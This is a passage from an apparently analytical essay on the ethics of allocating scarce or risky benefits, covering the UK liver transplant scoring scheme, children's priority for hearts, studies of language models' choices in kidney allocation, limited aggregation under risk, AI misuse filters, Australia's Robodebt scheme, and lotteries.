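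Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Without a transplant, the younger patients are predicted to live 598 days longer than the older ones, but with one the difference is only 26 days. The second difference is so small because the score caps survival at five years, so a recipient who lives for six years counts the same as one who lives for forty. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so most groups have an expected survival of about four and a half years. If survival with a transplant is about equal for everyone, a score designed to measure benefit mainly ranks patients by urgency, or how soon they would die without a transplant.

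The developers chose a five-year cap because longer follow-up data were not readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap would underestimate how much younger people gain. It also pointed out that children had their own route to a liver, while young adults had to compete with everyone else.

*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* suggests that a longer horizon would bring most adults' gains closer together rather than reverse the order and put the youngest first. It estimates gains over more than twelve years: 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. This method also stops counting at a fixed point, so it still misses some of what the young gain.

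The original model also predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. For the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the TBS. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the calculation in October 2022. Narayanan and colleagues think the error arose because the developers had fitted separate models to two different groups of patients. The error was hard to notice from the coefficients and showed up only when someone simulated patients with and without cancer.

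The same essay retells the Financial Times's account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal. This process falls short of Daniels's conditions of publicity and appeal, whatever the right balance between young and old.

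### What the scheme's defenders can say

If the predictions are accurate, a 65-year-old with the same blood results as a 30-year-old is closer to death. On this view, the old system neglected older patients and the TBS corrected that. Attia and colleagues note that after the scheme began, death rates became equal across age groups and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. But they argue that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate, and that deaths on the list are too narrow a measure of what transplants achieve.

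Newer figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, follows adults for a year after they joined the list. Since the scheme began, between 6% and 12% died or became too ill for a transplant, depending on the period, compared with 10% to 11% before. The share who got a transplant within a year also ranged from 59% to 74%, so changes in the supply of livers may explain part of the variation.

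One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. Giving priority to older patients therefore doesn't seem to have worsened early results, though one year is too short to test the complaint about lost decades. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than its predecessor. They suspect this is because it assesses need better, or because livers now go to the neediest patients in the country instead of in a region. If national sharing is the cause, a simpler urgency score might have done as well.

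### The same two patients under four rules

Comparing a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old, each with the median predictions for their age group, shows how much depends on the target. In this example, which uses invented lifespans, a transplant would give the younger patient 25 more years and the older one 12, all at a quality weight of 0.8. Without a transplant, the younger would end up with 25 lifetime QALYs and the older with 55. The Norwegian students' median weights for those totals were 2.5 and 1.3.

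| Rule | 30-year-old | 65-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (days left without a transplant) | 861 | 263 | The 65-year-old |
| TBS (days gained within five years) | 706 | 1,317 | The 65-year-old |
| QALYs gained over a whole life | 18 | 9 | The 30-year-old |
| The same QALYs with lifetime priority | 45 | 12 | The 30-year-old |

Maximising QALYs favours the younger patient only because of the lifespans assumed here. If both patients gained about six years, as the longer-horizon estimates suggest for people in their thirties and sixties, maximising QALYs would hardly distinguish between them. Lifetime priority is less sensitive to these assumptions. Even if the capped scores were the true gains, weighting them would give the 30-year-old about 1,765 and the 65-year-old about 1,712, removing the older patient's large lead and leaving the two practically tied. The relevance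 rule doesn't decide between them, because each patient's claim is strong enough to count against the other's.

The best argument for prioritising urgency is that more livers will become available. The 30-year-old can probably wait two years and the 65-year-old can't, so treating the older patient now might save both. The TBS compares a transplant today with no transplant at all, which overstates what someone loses by waiting for the next offer. But this argument works only if the younger patient reaches the top of the list in time. If many young adults have to become severely ill before they reach it, as the Edinburgh data suggest, some will die or become too sick for surgery while others move ahead of them.

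### Children and adult hearts

On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that urgently ill children in the UK would come ahead of adults for suitable adult hearts from the following week. It had previously offered most hearts from adult donors to super-urgent and urgent adults before children in the same categories. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported that urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. The service expects the change to increase children's heart transplants by a third.

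Several of the targets support the change. Rushton (2025), an analysis for the working group that reviewed the rules, found that children on the urgent list had worse outcomes than adults, and that the youngest and smallest did worst. One-year survival after a transplant was above 80% in every group, with no significant difference by age or weight. So children had greater need and could expect to do about as well after a transplant, at least in the first year. Lifetime priority also supports the change, because a child who dies has had few years of life.

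The working group reasoned that if older and larger children could use more adult hearts, smaller hearts might become available for younger children (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). Members also thought the public might want children to come first where the law allows it, and that a rule may lawfully use age if there is a clinical justification.

But the number of donor hearts has not grown, so some adults will wait longer and some may die. The expected increase of a third measures only the effect on children. As with livers, a fair assessment would also follow the patients who moved down the list.

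### What language models choose

Doctors and patients now also put such questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on choices that people had faced in earlier experiments. Each question asked which of two patients should get a single available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model answered a set of 14 such questions 60 times.

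When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Their choices differed from most people's more often when patients had different numbers of dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Overall, 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, while the minority share for the eight models with published figures was between 0.2% and 6%.

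The differences grew when considerations conflicted. In a comparison with 289 people, respondents usually chose the younger patient over the lighter drinker but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had also had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In deliberately controversial cases, models gave more weight than people to expected years gained and less to time spent waiting. They rarely chose to flip a coin, an option people used fairly often.

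*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reports a later experiment by some of the same researchers, with nearly the opposite result on coin flips. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Two patients needed a kidney. One had no history of unhealthy behaviour, and the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models chose that patient 9.4% of the time with reasoning switched on and 24.7% of the time without it. Most of their remaining answers left the choice to chance.

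Models and people held the patient about equally responsible for the behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But models rated using that behaviour to decide as much more unfair, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to the design of the cases. Here the two patients were medically equal and differed only in past behaviour, so a model that set the behaviour aside had no other basis for choosing between them. Changing the wording of the random option made no difference.

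People's answers are not a standard of correctness either. Transplant ethicists have no consensus that a former drinker should lose priority, so when a model's answer differs from the majority's, the model's may be better.

These experiments also cannot show how a deployed system would treat patients. They leave out tissue matching, transport and regulation. Choosing between two invented people is also different from following a rule for thousands of real ones, and in practice a doctor might ignore a model's advice. The TBS is a set of fixed equations, so researchers could run 1,808 patients' data through it and measure the age effect directly. To learn the same about a language model in a hospital, they would need its instructions, the records it is given, and data on who then received treatment.

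The instructions given to a model could greatly affect its choices. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 invented rare-disease cases, each with two defensible next steps. Among the GPT models, the odds of choosing the step that respected a patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the instructions said an individual was making the decision as when they said a committee was.

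Zhao and colleagues also conclude that models favour equal distribution of resources over patients' needs. All 11 models chose the option labelled "justice" more often than any other value, in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered it. Within that category, they most often chose equal distribution. But the study defines equal distribution in terms of whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Turning down such a therapy might protect other patients who need the money, which is also the purpose of NICE's threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models neglect need.

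## Should a system burden millions slightly to spare a few, or harm a few to benefit millions?

A transplant score ranks patients whom doctors have already examined, but the designer of a content filter or a benefits system has to set one rule for everyone who will use it, and seldom knows whom it will help or hurt. Across millions of users, tiny burdens add up to a large total, and a tiny risk to each person can make at least one death likely. If 100 million people each face a one-in-100-million chance of dying from a product, the expected number of deaths is one, and the chance of at least one death is about 63%.

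Limited aggregation compares claims by their strength, so it needs an account of how strong a claim is when the harm may never happen. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* shows why that account cannot simply value each possible outcome under the relevance rule and then average the values by probability. In its example, Xavier has a 99% risk of death, and there is a 10% chance that a billion other people will get headaches. Saving Xavier is worth a million points and curing a headache is worth one, but the headaches count only if Xavier turns out to be healthy. Treating Xavier scores about 990,000. Treating the others scores 1,000,000, because there is a 0.1% chance that Xavier is healthy and the others get headaches. The method therefore favors treating the others, even though Xavier is almost certain to die.

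Philosophers have developed two main alternatives. On the ex ante view, each person's claim is proportional to her expected loss, the size of the harm multiplied by her chance of suffering it. On the ex post view, a death that is sure to happen counts in full, even though nobody can say beforehand who will die.

### A filter with 100 million users

Suppose a filter imposes a burden of strength 0.001 on each of 100 million users, on the earlier scale where death is 100 and losing a finger is 9. Without the filter, exactly one person will die. As before, a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim. In one version, every user is equally likely to be the victim. In the other, the victim will be one of ten people whom the company can identify, each with a one-in-ten chance.

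| View | Risk spread over all users | Risk on ten known people |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | No filter: the burdens total 100,000 and the death 100 | No filter: the totals are the same |
| Ex ante limited aggregation | No filter: each user's risk has a strength of 0.000001, far less than her burden of 0.001 | Filter: each of the ten has a claim of 10, so the burdens don't count |
| Ex post limited aggregation | Filter: someone will lose 100, so the burdens don't count | Filter: for the same reason |

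Only the ex ante verdict changes, because the largest risk that any one person faces rises from one in 100 million to one in ten, while the burdens and the number of deaths stay the same. When the risk is spread evenly, the filter leaves every user worse off in expectation, since its burden on her outweighs the risk it removes by a factor of 1,000. All 100 million would vote against the filter, even though one of them would die without it.

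With these numbers, the ex ante view requires the filter if the risk falls on fewer than 25,000 people. The verdict can also change when the company learns more about who is at risk. If its engineers discover that only ten people with a rare condition were ever in danger, the ex ante view requires the filter, although only the engineers' knowledge has changed.

### Problems with both views

The best-known objection to the ex ante view concerns unidentified victims. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) gives an example in which a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. A rescuer can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted, who is certain to die otherwise. Each New Yorker faces a one in 10,000 risk, so on the ex ante view their claims don't count and the rescuer should save Ted. The same would be true however many New Yorkers the lottery picked,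 as long as each person's risk stayed that small.

The philosopher Johann Frick replies that claims are only one part of morality, and that the good of saving 800 people can outweigh Ted's claim. But Lazar points out that if total good can outweigh claims, enough headaches can outweigh a death after all. Francis adds that if Frick can describe a kind of good that favours saving the 800 but not preventing the headaches, that account would already be the theory everyone was looking for, and the separate appeal to claims would be unnecessary.

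The ex post view has the opposite problem of forbidding too much. A vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious disease but carries a one-in-a-million risk of death will kill about 100 of them, even though it may be a good bet for every child. Lazar argues that the ex post view would also rule out many construction projects, some air travel and driving to the shop for popcorn, because if enough people do these things for small benefits, they will eventually kill someone.

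Filters raise the same difficulty. Suppose the company considers 30,000 filters, each of which would prevent one random death and impose a burden of 0.001 on every user. Each filter is acceptable on the ex post view when judged alone. Together they impose a burden of 30 on each user, as bad as losing an arm, to remove a 0.03% risk of death. They would be unacceptable as a single package, because a burden of 30 is large enough to count against a death. The ex post verdict depends on whether the company considers its filters one at a time or together, and Lazar thinks defenders of the view still need a theory of such series.

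Francis has a deeper objection. In one case, 99 million people, including Bill, each hold one ticket in a 100-million-ticket lottery that kills the winner. Stopping the lottery would leave 99 million other people with broken fingers. On the ex post view, the broken fingers don't count, because a death is 99% likely. In a second case, only Bill has a ticket. Here the fingers must count, since it is permissible to drive to hospital with a broken finger even though driving puts pedestrians at a tiny risk. But Bill's risk is the same in both cases. If the fingers stop counting when others join him, the ticket holders' risks are being added together to exclude other people's claims. Limited aggregation was supposed to prevent that by comparing people one at a time.

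Michael Otsuka, who defends an ex post view, answers that the victim will be a real person even if nobody can name her yet. Francis replies that each of the 99 million people holds one ticket, so none of them faces a 99% risk. This is a strong argument against anyone who rejects full aggregation because persons are separate, but someone who rejects it only because headaches seem trivial beside a death can keep the ex post view.

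Both philosophers propose a compromise. Lazar's depends on what burden or risk a person would have to accept for the sake of others. Each user would have to accept a burden of 0.001 to prevent a death, so no user has a claim against the filter. Each would also have to accept a one-in-100-million risk of death to spare 100 million people that burden, so nobody has a claim to the filter either. With no claims on either side, the company compares the total harms and drops the filter because the users' combined burden is larger. But nobody has to accept a one-in-ten risk of death to spare strangers a nuisance, so the ten identifiable people get their filter. Lazar's principle also favors saving the 800 New Yorkers, because their combined expected deaths defeat Ted's claim.

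Francis separates two meanings of a claim's "strength". Whether a claim counts at all depends on the worst that could happen to the person. How much it weighs, and whether it can exclude other claims, depends on the person's expected loss. A small risk of death therefore always counts when weighed against a certain death, but it can't stop someone else's headache from counting.

Both proposals match the ex ante view on the filter, so both let a trivial convenience outweigh the death of an unknown person. Joe Horton finds it bizarre to allow this while forbidding the same trade when the victim is known. Francis responds with the example of in-flight entertainment. If deaths from air pollution rise in proportion to economic activity, making these systems kills perhaps 100 to 330 people a year, yet few people think airlines must remove the screens. Many more would object if the factories making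 the screens leaked a chemical certain to kill a few known people with a rare allergy. This difference in reaction may only reflect how easy it is to overlook deaths that nobody can trace.

### Misuse filters

AI companies screen conversations for requests that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and these filters also block some harmless requests. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a new version of its filter refused 0.05% of real traffic, so at most one in 2,000 requests was refused by mistake.

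The constitution Anthropic published the same month, which describes how its Claude models should behave, treats each answer as a policy. Claude usually can't check who is asking, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response overall. Some requests are so dangerous that it should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage or the benefits are large.

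"Best overall" sounds like full aggregation, though it could mean something else. On the numbers above, full aggregation would justify a filter once it prevented more than 1,000 expected deaths, which a filter against biological weapons conceivably could. Suppose a filter prevents 10,000 expected deaths, spread over eight billion people. Each person's risk then has a strength of only 0.000125, which is too weak to count against a user's burden of 0.001, so the filter is not justified on the standard ex ante view. On Francis's version, the risks count because they are risks of death, and the filter is justified because they add up to roughly 1,000,000, against 100,000 for the users' burdens. For rare catastrophes, this is a good reason to prefer his version.

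An average refusal rate also doesn't show who bears the burden. Virologists and security researchers ask innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, so a filter may block the same few people every week and hardly ever affect anyone else. Their claims would be much stronger than 0.001. Anthropic's policy also doesn't show that the company has struck the right balance. Judging that would require knowing how much harm the filter prevents, which is far harder to measure than the number of refusals.

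*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of aggregation that help locate these choices within a system. Value aggregation combines the considerations for and against an option. For a filter, this covers the weights of 0.001 and 100 and the decision to add them up. Uncertainty aggregation combines possible situations and rival moral views, and covers how the filter treats risk. Social aggregation combines people's judgments about what to do, and covers whose opinions shape the rule.

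Baum and Slavkovik's own example is a platform that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Leaving it up gets two favourable marks and one unfavourable, while removing it gets one of each. If the platform counts favourable marks, the photograph stays up. If it looks only at the most decisive consideration for each option, the result is a tie, and if it lets any unfavourable mark veto an option, both are ruled out. Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking the public doesn't avoid such choices, because someone still has to decide who gets a say and how to combine the answers. A vote among the filter's users, for instance, would leave out potential victims who don't use the product.

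Baum and Slavkovik already make some of these choices in their mathematics. They require that adding any positive value to an option raise its total, which the relevance rule denies for claims that are too weak. Their formula for uncertainty averages an option's value across possible situations, the same method that failed Xavier. A programmer who copied both definitions would have largely rejected limited aggregation before choosing any weights.

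### Robodebt

Unlike the filter, some systems harm a few people severely while many gain a little. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the scheme averaged annual earnings from tax records over the year. If the average was higher than the income someone had reported, they had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, or repay the supposed overpayment.

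Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July, when the Australian tax year begins, to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those months. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have been working while on benefits, and the scheme bills her.

In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had conceded a test case in November 2019, when the court declared that averaging could not establish that the claimant, Deanna Amato, owed anything. Refunds followed, and a class action added A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers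 of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Condemning most of this scheme does not require a theory of aggregation, because the government unlawfully demanded money without showing that people owed it. The scheme also fails under full aggregation, since the government had to return the money and the distress brought no matching benefit.

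A hypothetical lawful scheme in which 95% of the debts are real helps isolate the wrong of aggregation. Checking each debt by hand would cost every taxpayer A$2, and skipping the checks would wrongly charge one recipient in twenty A$4,000. With enough taxpayers, full aggregation would favour skipping the checks. Limited aggregation would favour keeping them, because A$2 is too little to count against either the A$4,000 that some recipients lose (ex post) or the A$200 that each recipient can expect to lose (ex ante). Under full aggregation, giving extra weight to people on low incomes would strengthen the case for checking, but the combined savings of enough taxpayers could still outweigh it.

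### Justification and lotteries

One proposed safeguard is to require that a system be justifiable to everyone it affects. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that neither aligning AI with its users' intentions nor making it helpful, honest and harmless is enough, because neither takes this requirement seriously. They would align AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. Robodebt would fail the justifiability requirement, since no official could have justified the debt to the woman in the example, who never earned the wages it was based on.

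However, the parties may never agree on principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this worry but considers it less serious when a system hardly affects outsiders, because people who disagree can then use different systems. This doesn't apply to a weapons filter, which affects outsiders more than slightly. It also matters who takes part. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) distinguishes reasoning by oneself about what others could accept from actually arguing with them, and notes that language models still simulate such deliberation poorly on contested ethical questions.

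Even a real discussion would not settle the dispute about risk. Beforehand, the company can justify dropping the filter to each of its 100 million users by showing that the filter burdens her more than she can expect to benefit from it. It can give the same reason afterwards to the family of the one who died, but they may reasonably ask why her prospects should matter more than her death.

When several people have good claims to something that only one can have, another remedy is to draw lots. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on John Broome's view that a claim remains even when a stronger one outweighs it. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it because of a two-point difference. Broome would hold a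 lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that it would be very unfair if someone who stood to lose a finger won the medicine over someone who would die without it.

Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, in which a programme might give half its places to the people with the strongest claims and draw lots for the rest among those near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter of predictions was right only about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery reduced this success rate by 0.8%. When predictions are that uncertain, the ranking near the cut-off means little, so a lottery there sacrifices little accuracy. There is good reason not to hold a lottery when the gap is as wide as Hooker's.

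Lotteries can also stop the same people from losing everywhere. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that one employer who rejects you for an arbitrary reason usually doesn't wrong you, because you can apply elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same software, the others are likely to reject you too. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screener. They propose keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision. If one model overlooks Alice and another overlooks Juan, both could still get interviews somewhere.

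This spreads mistakes across more people without making them rarer. It also does little for someone whom all the models underrate, which is likely when developers train them on the same data. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that switching between equally good models won't produce every equally good allocation, so a direct lottery may reach people whom a mixture of models would miss.

Neither kind of lottery suits the two main cases here. If a misuse filter let some dangerous requests through at random, an attacker could keep asking until one succeeded. Robodebt was not dividing up a scarce good. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal trials because each defendant's guilt is a separate question from anyone else's, and the same is true of whether a person owes a debt.
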